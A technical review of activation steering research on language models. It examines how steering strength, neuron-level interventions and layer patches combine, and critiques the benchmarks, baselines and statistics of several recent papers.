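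A global steering vector has the same limits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength α grows, a transformer's logits approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt. Therefore, no model with a final normalization can respond in proportion to α at every strength. It is still an open question how large α can get before the response stops being linear.

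They show that in their simplified model, steering with a strength α near zero raises cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in proportion to α². Doubling a small strength in that model doubles the change in every logit but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy. This helps explain why modest steering can do little harm to a model's predictions, while stronger steering quickly does much more.

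They tested these predictions on 12 concepts, such as joy and mathematics, in 11 language models. They built each steering vector from 500 generated texts that express the concept and 500 that don't. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed the predicted U shape around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths. To measure how often the concept appeared, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether each continuation contained it. The share judged to contain the concept mostly followed an S-curve. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

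The theory also implies that a token's probability peaks at different strengths for different prompts, so even a perfectly chosen direction would have no single best strength.

Other measured curves range from nearly straight to erratic. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for five moral foundations. Straight lines fitted all five responses with an R² of at least 0.90, for both dense vectors and sparse features. This is the clearest evidence here for proportional effects, but an R² of 0.90 is a lenient threshold, because a straight line fitted to a response that grows with the square of strength, sampled evenly from zero upwards, has an R² of about 0.94.

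*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that five traits responded to steering strength in three ways. Steering for autonomy and deference worked better as strength increased, until the output suddenly collapsed. Steering for eagerness to use tools made performance worse at middle strengths and produced a new, stable behaviour at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, more strength only suppressed what the model usually did.

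The paper concludes that collapse depends on a vector's direction as well as its length. As an example, it notes that steering at strength 3 caused collapse with the deference vector but not with the autonomy vector. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so length alone could explain the difference.

### Basins in activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, offer an explanation for responses that stay flat and then jump. They rotate an activation while keeping its length fixed, pass each rotated version through several layers, and measure how fast the output changes with the angle. The output changes slowly around activations from real text, in regions they call basins, and quickly between two such activations.

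A small push within a basin has little effect because the later layers compress the difference, but a push across the boundary has a large effect because they stretch it. Synthetic activations with the same overall statistics as real ones lack these boundaries, which suggests that they reflect something the model learned from text.

To test whether basins matter for steering, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese at layer 16, using the mean-difference vector between Chinese and English Wikipedia. Along this direction they found two basins, one where activations produced English next tokens and one where they produced Chinese.

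They then set the strength separately for each token, so that its activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. They compared this with using the vector at its original strength, at a single strength tuned on 1,000 activations, and at the best strength for each token, chosen with knowledge of the result. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese, across 10,000 test tokens from each source.

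| How the strength is set | English Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original strength | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Set by the basin, per token | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Chosen with hindsight, per token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Tuning one shared strength added 9 points on Wikipedia and 16 on other text. Choosing the strength for each token with hindsight added a further 11 and 8 points, which is roughly what was lost by using the same strength for every token. The basin method recovered about a tenth of this loss on Wikipedia and two-fifths on other text. It beat the tuned strength by a statistically significant margin in both cases, so the basins carry information about what strength to use. Most of the remaining variation between tokens must come from something else.

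This problem comes from using the same strength on different tokens. In the invented example, it came from using the same strength on different neurons, A and B, on the same prompt. DSI removes the problem between neurons but not between tokens.

### Whether the S-curve explains the bending

Bigelow and colleagues derive an S-curve from linear log-odds, and this curve explains some of the evidence against proportional effects. It can account for the share of texts containing a concept, and can make a modest change in strength look like an on/off switch.

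The S-curve doesn't explain the single-neuron curves, because Ernst and colleagues measured them in logits, where a linear readout would give straight lines. An S-curve also moves in only one direction, so it cannot explain a logit that rises and then falls as strength increases.

A defender of the linear model could still object that a single logit doesn't determine the log-odds, since the correct token's logit can fall while the token becomes more likely, if competing logits fall faster. DSI's search avoids this ambiguity by minimising cross-entropy, which depends on the correct token's probability. Plotting the same neurons' effects in log-odds would show whether the bends remain.

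If neurons' effects do curve as strength increases, some of the curvature could still come from normalization alone. In the example with a starting logit of 4, a dose of 0.3 raises the logit by 0.69, where a straight line would predict 0.9. One can calculate this shortfall for any neuron from the residual stream, the neuron's write vector and the unembedding matrix. Any further curvature would have to come from how later attention and feed-forward blocks respond.

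## Whether the effects of several interventions add up

In the same translation test, Ernst and colleagues also strengthened pairs of neurons from different layers, chosen from the 16 top-ranked neurons, and varied both strengths. The correct token's logit was highest when the two strengths differed, which they describe as an interaction effect.

### What a grid of strengths can show

Unequal best strengths don't prove that two neurons interact. In the earlier example of effects 4s − s² and 8s − s², the best strengths were 2 and 4, although the effects added exactly. Neurons can also interact and have equal best strengths. Suppose strengths s₁ and s₂ together change the logit by

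4s₁ − s₁² + 4s₂ − s₂² − s₁s₂

Each neuron alone works best at strength 2, where its effect is 4. But setting both to 2 also gives an effect of only 4, because the last term subtracts 4. The best joint setting is 4/3 for each neuron, with an effect of 5.3.

The direct test is to subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect. If the effects added up, the difference would be zero at every pair of strengths, but in this example it is −s₁s₂. A grid that includes zero strength for each neuron contains all the measurements needed for this test, but Ernst and colleagues do not report the difference. Their description supports setting neurons to different strengths, but we can't tell from it how strongly the neurons interact.

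Another check on the grid is whether the peak moves. If the effects add, strengthening one neuron moves the other's whole curve up or down but leaves its peak in the same place. In the example, the best s₁ falls from 2 to 1 when s₂ rises from 0 to 2, so the effects don't add. A moving peak is especially good evidence of interaction because any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs leaves each peak where it was.

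### Instruction vectors

More detailed measurements exist for whole layers. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models summarize an instruction before reading the query that follows it. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each at three stages of training: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), and the model after further training on preferences between answers (DPO).

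The experiments used eight tasks. In four of them, the model has to give, respectively, the comparative of an adjective, the antonym of an adjective, an animal's typical colour, and whether an animal can fly. The other four, from the BigBench benchmark, involve metaphors, indirect answers, counting objects and sarcasm.

For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, which is always a punctuation mark, and called the recorded vectors instruction vectors. They then ran the query with a filler token in place of the instruction and replaced the filler's residual stream with the instruction vector at one or two layers. They measured the change in the correct token's logit and in its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the token is the model's top choice, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth.

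Bigoulaeva and colleagues also reworded each instruction 200 times and trained a linear classifier on some of the resulting vectors. It identified the task for the remaining vectors with over 98% accuracy, though rewordings of one instruction may share words that give the task away, such as "antonym". But they also report that patching two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each alone, and they call the vectors "superadditive". They see this as a challenge to the linear representation hypothesis, but linear representations don't require additive effects, as the toy case in the first section showed.

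Their effect sizes vary more than you would expect from their conclusion. They list only the ten largest effects for each model and task, so some single-layer values in this table are upper limits.

| Model and task | Layers | Measure | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base, can fly | 4, 8 | Reciprocal rank | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 7B SFT, can fly | 0, 13 | Reciprocal rank | 0.02 | at most 0.01 | 0.06 |
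| 1B base, colour | 6, 7 | Reciprocal rank | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1B DPO, antonym | 0, 3 | Reciprocal rank | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1B base, colour | 6, 14 | Logit | 0.55 | at most 0.37 | 1.15 |
| 7B DPO, can fly | 0, 1 | Logit | 4.05 | 3.44 | 4.41 |

The effects clearly don't add up. The first two pairs and the fifth have a larger effect than the sum of their layers' separate effects. The other three have a smaller effect than that sum, and the antonym pair does worse than either of its layers alone.

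### Why replacements are hard to add

Replacing a vector at two layers differs from adding two steering vectors. The patch at the higher layer overwrites the lower patch's result at the filler token, so the lower patch matters only through information that moved to other tokens between the two layers. If the two vectors contain mostly the same information, the second patch adds little, and the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

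A different problem can make patches look superadditive. Suppose disturbing the filler token lowers the logit by 5, however many layers are patched, and the instruction content from each layer raises it by 1. Either patch alone changes the logit by −4, and both together change it by −3. The separate effects sum to −8, so the joint effect is 5 higher than the sum, even though the effects of the instruction content add exactly.

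Something like this may have happened with antonyms in the 1B base model. Patching layer 3 alone lowered the correct logit by 5.42, and patching layer 1 alone lowered it by at least 6.49. Patching both lowered it by 5.60. That is more than 6 logits less than the sum of the separate drops, but still slightly worse than patching layer 3 alone.

### What the significance tests show

Bigoulaeva and colleagues support their claim with t-tests on the ten strongest patches for each model and task. For each prompt, they recorded whether the joint effect was at least as large as the sum of the separate effects. Every test they report has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁹⁸.

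The reported numbers suggest an error. A t-value is the observed average minus a comparison value, divided by the standard error. Here the average is the share of prompts that pass, so the natural comparison value is 0.5. The reported t-values instead fit 100 prompts and a comparison value of 50. If a single prompt out of 100 passes, the average and the standard error are both 0.01, and the t-value is

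(0.01 − 50) / 0.01 = −4,999

If 99 prompts pass, it is −4,901. Both numbers appear in the paper's results. With a comparison value of 50, any data would look significant, even if every prompt failed.

If this reading is right, we can calculate how many prompts passed from the t-values and p-values. For layers 4 and 8 in the 1B base model, the most striking pair in the table, 57 out of 100 prompts passed. A t-test against 0.5 would give a t-value of about 1.4, which is not significant by the usual standard. The other nine patches for the same task and model passed on 70 to 91 prompts. In the 1B SFT model, however, the strongest pair for this task passed on only 39.

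Counting prompts also ignores the size of the effects and treats ties as successes. For antonyms, the pair of layers 0 and 3 passed on 67 prompts, although its average effect was only a third of the sum. The average effects are therefore more informative than these tests, but they have no error estimates.

### How the scale creates or hides an interaction

Effects can add on one scale but not on another. In an earlier example, they added in log-odds but appeared superadditive in probability. How effects combine in probability also depends on the starting probability. Suppose each of two interventions adds 2 to the log-odds of the correct answer. The table gives the resulting gains in probability, in percentage points.

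| Log-odds before | Each alone | Sum of both | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10 | 20 | 48 |
| −2 | 38 | 76 | 76 |
| 0 | 38 | 76 | 48 |

Measured in probabilities, the same two interventions look superadditive on a hard prompt, additive on an easier one, and subadditive on one where the probability was already 50%. A researcher comparing tasks of different difficulty this way could easily mistake the pattern for a difference in how the model processes the tasks.

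Reciprocal rank distorts effects even more, because moving from second place to first gains 0.5, while moving from tenth to ninth gains 0.01. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 0.5 and nine competitors have logits of 1 to 9. One intervention adds 4 to the correct token's logit and lifts it from tenth place to sixth. Another adds 5 and, on its own, lifts it from tenth to fifth. Together they add 9 and lift it to first. The separate gains in reciprocal rank are 0.07 and 0.10, but the joint gain is 0.90.

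So it matters whether the superadditive pairs remain superadditive when measured in logits. We can't tell from the published logits for layers 4 and 8 in the 1B base model. The ten best patches for that model and task all lowered the correct token's logit, and this pair isn't among them, so it must have lowered the logit by at least 0.77. The correct token's rank improved anyway, presumably because the logits of competing tokens fell further.

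In the 7B SFT model, intervening on layer 0 alone raised the logit by 2.25, and intervening on layers 0 and 13 together raised it by 2.26. These effects are superadditive in logits only if layer 13 alone barely changes the logit or lowers it. The colour task gives better evidence of superadditivity, because intervening on layers 6 and 14 together raised the logit by 1.15, while their separate effects add up to at most 0.92.

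Logits are also an imperfect measure because a large vector can raise them for all tokens at once, which is why Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on reciprocal rank. Log-odds would avoid this problem without the jumps in reciprocal rank, and would allow a direct test of the linear model from Bigelow and colleagues.

If two interventions each help on a prompt but together do worse than one of them alone, no rescaling that preserves order can make their effects add. The antonym pair of layers 0 and 3 has this pattern on average, but an average over prompts can show the pattern even when the effects add in logits on every prompt. Suppose each patch helps greatly on half the prompts and hurts on the other half, where the correct token already ranks so low that its reciprocal rank can hardly fall. If the patches help on opposite halves, they can cancel exactly in logits on every prompt, although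 each alone has a positive average effect in reciprocal rank.

### Selecting a circuit

Bigoulaeva and colleagues interpret instruction vectors as "circuit selectors", which determine the route that information takes through later layers. Selectors would naturally produce superadditive effects, because one layer's vector could open a route for content that another layer's vector supplies, and neither would do much alone.

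To look for such routes, they replace each nonlinear step with a linear map that gives the same output on the current input. The forward pass then becomes a sum over paths from input tokens to the answer. There are too many paths to trace, so at each attention head they follow only the token with the largest attention weight. They then count the paths that would place the correct answer in the top 100.

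Of the tokens examined, the last token of the instruction usually started the most such paths. The exception was the task about flying, whose instruction has two sentences. The first sentence already states the whole question, and the full stop after it started more paths than the last token did.

They next compared the attention heads on these paths for the two adjective tasks. In the 1B DPO model, the overlap between the two sets of heads (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.91 in layers 0 to 2, 0.29 in layers 6 to 9, and 0.50 in layers 10 to 15. This fits their account that early layers process any instruction in much the same way and later layers specialize.

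They also conclude that these vectors' ability to select circuits comes from instruction tuning, but the evidence depends on the tracing method. In layers 10 to 15, the overlap was higher in the base model than in the DPO model, at 0.71, so the base model's late layers specialized less. When they followed the two most-attended tokens at each head, the order reversed, with overlaps of 0.58 for the base model and 0.83 for the DPO model.

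The tracing involves no intervention, so it can't show that an instruction vector causes the choice of heads. Late heads might differ between tasks because the tasks call for different answers. One could test the account by inserting the vector for one task while the model performs another, then checking whether the late heads change accordingly.

These experiments are evidence about layers, not individual neurons. Each patch replaces the token's entire residual stream, which is a far larger change than strengthening one neuron. In the earlier product example, the interaction grew with the square of the strength, so two whole layers could interact strongly even if the effects of small changes to any two neurons in them almost add up.

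### When later components compensate

A model may also compensate for a change, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, a later one often partly compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found partial compensation after removing single attention heads, though the amount varied widely between prompts. They traced some of this compensation to the final normalization.

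Normalization can make the effect of removing two heads larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the residual stream is (2, 2), two heads each contribute 1 to the first coordinate, and the correct logit is the first coordinate after the model rescales the stream to length 1. The logit is 0.71. Without one head, the stream is (1, 2) and the logit is 0.45, a drop of 0.26. Without both heads, the logit is 0, a drop of 0.71, which is more than twice the drop from removing one. Removing one head also shortens the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what remains, partly offsetting the loss.

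Such components can look superadditive or not, depending on whether the experimenter inserts or removes them. In the next table, the output is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. Insertion starts with neither component present, and removal starts with both.

| Relation between components | Insert one | Insert both | Remove one | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
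| Both are necessary | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, their effects are subadditive under insertion and superadditive under removal. If both are necessary, the pattern reverses. Bigoulaeva and colleagues insert instruction vectors into a run that lacks the instruction, so their superadditive pairs resemble components that are both necessary. Studies of self-repair remove components instead. Removing one at a time misses some losses, which suggests that the components can replace each other.

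### Ranking components one at a time

These cases are a problem for any method that scores components separately. Removing one component at a time gives both members of a pair a score of zero when either is enough, and inserting one at a time does the same when both are necessary. Insertion also gives two interchangeable components equally high scores, so a method that keeps the top scorers may include both when one would do. Todd and colleagues select attention heads by insertion, so their ranking is subject to both insertion errors.

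Bigoulaeva and colleagues similarly conclude that a component can look unimportant when a component it depends on is inactive. Layers are few enough to test in combination. A 16-layer model has 120 pairs and a 32-layer model has 496, and their patching runs took about 4 hours per task for the 1B models and 24 hours for the 7B models. They also tested triples in the 1B models. In the base model, the best gain in reciprocal rank for the task about flying rose from 0.17 with two layers to 0.22 with three, while for antonyms it stayed at 0.16.

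Neurons form far too many pairs for this, so DSI recalculates each neuron's score as it changes the set. Once one neuron is in the set, the score of a second neuron falls if the two are interchangeable and rises if they depend on each other. For example, if the output is a × b and both activations are 0.1, each neuron has a gradient of 0.1. When a search raises a to 1, the gradient for b also rises to 1.

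## Whether neuron-level steering controls models better

Re-estimating every neuron's effect as the set changes takes more computation than ranking the neurons once, so it should steer models better to justify the extra work. Ernst and colleagues compared DSI with function vectors on 12 tasks from Todd and colleagues, using Llama 3.2 (3B), Qwen 3 (8B) and Gemma 3 (4B). The answer appears in the prompt in the six "extractive" tasks but not in the six "abstractive" ones. One extractive task is to pick the fruit from a list that also contains two animals, and one abstractive task is to name the company behind a product.

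They steered the models on up to 200 new queries per task, without worked examples, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right, even if later tokens were wrong. The table gives average accuracy. The larger DSI sets have as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, between 2,560 and 4,096.

| Method | Llama, abstractive | Qwen, abstractive | Gemma, abstractive | Llama, extractive | Qwen, extractive | Gemma, extractive |
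|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Function vector, one-third depth | 0.36 | 0.16 | – | 0.43 | 0.41 | – |
| Function vector, best layer | 0.57 | 0.33 | – | 0.63 | 0.43 | – |
| DSI, 64 neurons | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DSI, larger sets | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

DSI is also more consistent across tasks than function vectors. With 64 neurons, its lowest score on an abstractive task was 0.74 in Llama and 0.70 in the other two models, and it scored at least 0.94 on every extractive task. Function vectors at their best layer ranged from 0.00 to 0.92 on Llama's abstractive tasks and from 0.00 to 0.97 on Qwen's, so their averages combine good results with complete failures. Excluding the task that scored zero, their average on Llama's abstractive tasks would be 0.68.

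The Llama baseline looks reasonable. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* found that function vectors taken from written instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Todd and colleagues report higher figures, but only for queries that the model already answers correctly with ten examples. Ernst and colleagues describe no such filter.

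The Qwen baseline is harder to trust. Its highest score on any extractive task is 0.97 at one-third depth but only 0.88 at each task's best layer. A task's best layer can't score lower than another layer on the same queries, so the two sets of scores may come from different queries, or the search for the best layer may have skipped some layers.

Gemma 3 has no baseline because its extra normalization rules out adding function vectors directly. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also reports no success with function vectors on Gemma 3. Taking a vector directly from the residual stream, as Hendel and colleagues do, would have avoided the problem.

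### What refinement adds

Ernst and colleagues also ran DSI without its refinement step, applying the same multiplier, tuned between 0.01 and 50, to all the top-ranked neurons. Here are the results on abstractive tasks.

| Method | Llama, 64 neurons | Llama, 3,072 neurons | Qwen, 64 neurons | Qwen, 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared strength | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| After refinement | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

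With 64 neurons, DSI leads the best function vectors by 32 points in Llama and 54 in Qwen, and refinement accounts for 23 and 34 of those points. With the larger sets, DSI leads by 33 and 56 points, but refinement accounts for only 6 and 9. Refinement helps small sets more, which makes sense because one badly chosen neuron matters more among 64 than among 3,072.

The neuron view does not easily explain the results for the larger sets with one shared strength. These sets rely on a first-order estimate that ignores interactions, yet they beat the best function vectors by 27 points in Llama and 47 in Qwen. Most of the gap on these tasks must therefore come from something other than a correction for nonlinear effects. It could come from the gradient, which favours neurons that raise the right answer, from access to every layer, or from the tuned multiplier, since Ernst and colleagues describe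 no search over strength for function vectors. They did compare the total size of the interventions and found that no method's were generally larger than the others'.

The modified gradient is less clearly useful than refinement. Ernst and colleagues say that both contribute consistently, but without refinement the ordinary gradient did better in five of the 12 combinations of model, task type and set size. The largest difference favoured the modified gradient, which scored 0.80 on abstractive tasks with Qwen's larger sets, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary gradient. Ernst and colleagues didn't run refinement from the ordinary gradient, so we don't know how much the finished method depends on the modification.

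Even the 23 and 34 points from refinement don't measure nonlinearity, because refinement also changes the objective. The initial ranking uses the correct token's logit, while the search minimises cross-entropy, which also depends on the competing tokens. Suppose the strongest competitor starts 1 ahead of the correct token. Neuron A raises both logits by 3, and neuron B raises only the correct one, by 2. The initial method ranks A higher, which leaves the answer wrong. The search selects B, which puts the correct token 1 ahead. Refinement therefore corrects the answer even though every effect in this example is linear.

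Refinement also fits up to 64 strengths, or in some cases thousands, to the right answers, and it gets ten attempts. Function vectors use some supervision too. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that they need labelled examples to select heads or layers, and its own tests use 32 examples. But choosing a few heads gives a method much less freedom to fit the answers than setting every strength separately.

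One could isolate the contribution of nonlinear effects by running the same search on a linear approximation of all the logits, then testing the result in the real network. Any extra accuracy from the ordinary search would come from tracking how the effects change as the search proceeds.

### A trained vector at one layer

If much of the gain comes from fitting to the right answers, a dense vector should benefit from such fitting too. DSI provides some evidence for this. When Ernst and colleagues searched only one layer, a third of the way up the network, sets of 64 or more neurons still steered effectively, though smaller sets did substantially better when spread over several layers.

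In Llama and Qwen, changing neurons at one layer is the same as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream. The single-layer result therefore shows a global direction succeeding when a better search finds it. However, the test covers only one depth, and DSI mostly chooses neurons in middle and later layers when its choice is unrestricted. Small sets of neurons might have lost less at a layer DSI would have chosen.

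In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train dense vectors that make the correct answer more likely when added to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. They did not limit how many coordinates a vector could change. They tested the vectors on three datasets of word tasks like those Todd and colleagues used, and on four classification datasets. The table shows average accuracy without worked examples.

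| Where they added the vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, last token | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Layer 16, last five tokens | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Every fourth layer, last token | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Every fourth layer, last five tokens | 0.4% | 51.4% |

Training one vector at one layer added 46 points, and eight worked examples in the prompt gave slightly under 80%. Training a separate vector at every fourth layer brought no further gain. (The function vectors did badly in that setup because Yang and colleagues added the same vector at each of those layers.) The models and tasks differ from those used for DSI, so we can't subtract one gain from the other. But training gained this much without sparsity, neuron selection or several layers, so it's hard to attribute DSI's lead over function vectors to those features.

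Part of the 46 points may come from the trained vector supplying the expected labels, which a classification prompt without examples doesn't provide. A vector trained on one dataset about whether a sentence follows from another scored 46% on a second such dataset with the same labels, "true" and "false", but 1.3% or less on the other five datasets. Among DSI's 12 tasks, only sentiment has fixed labels of this kind.

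Yang and colleagues also argue that the later layers transmit the vector's effect almost linearly. For sentiment classification, they added noise to the trained vector, recorded how the final layer's activations changed, and fitted a matrix that predicts the change from the vector. They then used the matrix to build a new vector that should raise the logits of both "positive" and "negative". The new vector worked about as well as the trained one at most layers.

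This supports a linear description near the trained vector, at the strength used in training. It doesn't show whether doubling the strength would double the effect. Because the constructed vector promotes both labels, which label the model outputs for each review still depends on the rest of the network.

### Steering open-ended text

One-token answers are a narrow test of control. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark in which the model has to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

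score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0 instead of their ordinary average of 1.33, so a method gets no points for inserting the concept into nonsense. For each concept, Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then score the best one on five others. These are the average scores for steering at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, with prompting for comparison.

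| Method | Gemma 2 (2B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.001 | 0.024 |

ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect a concept and to produce example answers that contain it. Like the mean-difference method, it steers by adding a fixed vector at one layer, but it scores two to three times as high. The supervised steering vector was also trained, but only to produce the example answers, and it scored almost nothing. Wu and colleagues fixed the length of the other vectors at 1 but not the length of this one, so the strengths they tried may have suited it badly.

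Supervision also helps sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) report that steering with features chosen and labelled by a supervised procedure performs almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. They also find that high sparsity may not be essential for steering with such features.

Ernst and colleagues ran DSI on 500 concepts in each of the two Gemma 2 models. They used 72 answers with the concept and 72 without it to search for neurons that make answers with the concept more likely. With as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates (2,304 and 3,584), DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods. It did as well with 1,024 neurons, but scores fell with smaller sets. They describe even 64 neurons as on par with dense baselines, but those baselines range from nearly 0 to 0.63 in the table above, so "on par" could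 mean any score in that range. They took the comparison scores from Wu and colleagues instead of rerunning those methods.

Parity is a much weaker result than a lead of 30 or 50 points. The choice of baselines could explain the difference. On the 12 tasks, Ernst and colleagues compared DSI with vectors built from averages, whereas recent dense methods such as ReFT-r1 are trained. If training produced most of DSI's lead on those tasks, the lead should shrink against trained baselines. The search may also have found worse neurons on AxBench, where they cut it to two restarts and 30 steps to save computation.

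### Neurons shared by most concepts

Ernst and colleagues examined which neurons DSI chose in 256-neuron interventions on the 9B model, for 150 text concepts that it had steered well. Although the concepts ranged from punctuation to religion, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the interventions. They suggest that these neurons support processes common to expressing any concept.

The training data could provide a more mundane explanation. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers that contain a concept, and Gemma wrote the answers that don't. Because the two sets differ in authorship as well as content, neurons that make Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini would help on every concept's training examples. Running DSI with GPT-4o-mini answers in both sets, with the concept in only one, would show how many of the 81 remain.

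The rest of each set does seem related to the concept. When Ernst and colleagues grouped concepts by how many neurons their interventions shared, one group contained legal terms, court orders and political language, and another contained food, music and social gatherings. The largest group is less coherent, though, and includes security, real estate, cities and hadron physics.

### One coordinate against a whole attention head

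*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* argues for steering individual neurons, without searching over interactions. Its first experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and one attention head in layer 27 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. The unsteered model answered 70.52% correctly. SADI, a method that scales all 128 of a head's coordinates to suit each prompt, raised this to 73.70%. The researchers then steered single coordinates, trying every fourth one. Some lowered accuracy, but one raised it to 74.53%. Steering four helpful coordinates together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones to those four lowered it.

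This is clear evidence that coordinates differ in their effects, but a linear model allows such differences. The paper's own explanation is also linear. It treats each coordinate as promoting its own set of output tokens and uses a first-order estimate to justify how it selects coordinates.

The comparison with SADI is also biased towards the single coordinate, because the paper describes no separate data for choosing the best of the 32 it tried. The single coordinate leads SADI by 27 of the 3,270 test questions, and the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 25 questions. If 32 equally good coordinates had independent errors of that size, the best would score about 52 questions above its true value on average. The real bias is smaller, because all the coordinates are tested on the same questions and their errors are largely correlated, but a lead of 27 questions could easily depend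 on it.

Steering the single coordinate also does not beat whole-vector steering in general. In the paper's main comparison, a mean-difference vector that changes all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream reaches 74.98% on BoolQ in the same model.

The full method, AUSteer, chooses up to 100 coordinates based on r, the share of example pairs in which the activation is higher for the right answer than for a wrong one. It picks the most consistent coordinates, those with r near 1 or 0, and scales their activations by large factors. If r = 0.9 and the strength α is 10, it adds 9 times the activation to itself, so 2 becomes 20. If the activation is instead lower for the right answer in 90% of pairs, AUSteer subtracts 9 times the activation, so 2 becomes −16. The paper states that this scaling preserves the activation's sign, but at the strengths it used, between 8 and 100, the sign flips for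 every chosen coordinate whose activation is usually lower for the right answer.

The table shows average accuracy on three commonsense tasks and two sets of arithmetic problems.

| Method | Llama 2-7B-Chat | Gemma 2 (9B) | Qwen 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| Mean difference, whole residual stream | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
| SADI | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| AUSteer on attention heads | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
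| AUSteer on feed-forward blocks | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

The better version of AUSteer leads SADI by 1.9 to 2.4 points and the other by 0.2 to 0.8, but which version is better varies by model. The choice of settings matters less here than it did for the single coordinate. When the researchers tuned the strength and the number of coordinates on only 100 validation examples, the Llama average was 61.03, compared with 61.34 for the full search.

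They also removed parts of the method one at a time in Gemma 2, starting from 83.96:

| Change to AUSteer | Average accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same strength for every chosen coordinate | 83.04 | −0.92 |
| Fixed vector instead of multiplication | 82.05 | −1.91 |
| Random coordinates | 79.08 | −4.88 |

The fixed-vector version of AUSteer changes a small set of well-chosen coordinates by the same amounts on every prompt, as DSI does. It scores 0.9 points above the mean-difference vector for the whole stream, and letting the change vary with the prompt adds twice as much. These results are therefore at least as strong evidence that the right change depends on context as they are for choosing individual neurons. The 0.92 points gained from separate strengths are evidence for setting neurons individually, although the strengths are based on each coordinate's consistency across pairs,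 without measuring curvature or interaction.

The paper sums up its findings as steering less to achieve more. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, accuracy in Llama 2 fell from 82.8% with fewer than 100 coordinates to 73.2% with 500 and 70.4% with 10,000, slightly below the unsteered model's 70.8%. By contrast, DSI's average on Llama's abstractive tasks, with one shared strength, rose from 0.66 to 0.84 as the set grew from 64 neurons to 3,072. The mean-difference vector changes all 4,096 coordinates of the stream and still reaches 75.2% on COPA. The decline on COPA therefore seems to come from AUSteer's rule for choosing and multiplying coordinates.

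### Costs and side effects

Changing fewer coordinates saves almost no time once preparation is done. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* reports that running seven tasks on Gemma 2 (9B) took 54 minutes 41 seconds with AUSteer, 55 minutes 5 seconds with SADI and 53 minutes 12 seconds without steering. Preparation took just under 15 minutes for each method, and neither needs gradients.

Preparing DSI takes much more computation than computing a mean difference. Fifty steps, ten restarts and 100 prompts amount to as many as 50,000 forward and backward passes for each new task, and more when the optimiser has to try several step sizes. A mean difference from the same data takes 200 forward passes. Training a dense vector also needs gradients, and takes about as much computation as light fine-tuning. In one sentiment test by Yang and colleagues, their vector took 0.049 seconds per training example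 and reached 92.9% accuracy, while a small LoRA took 0.053 seconds and reached 91.6%.

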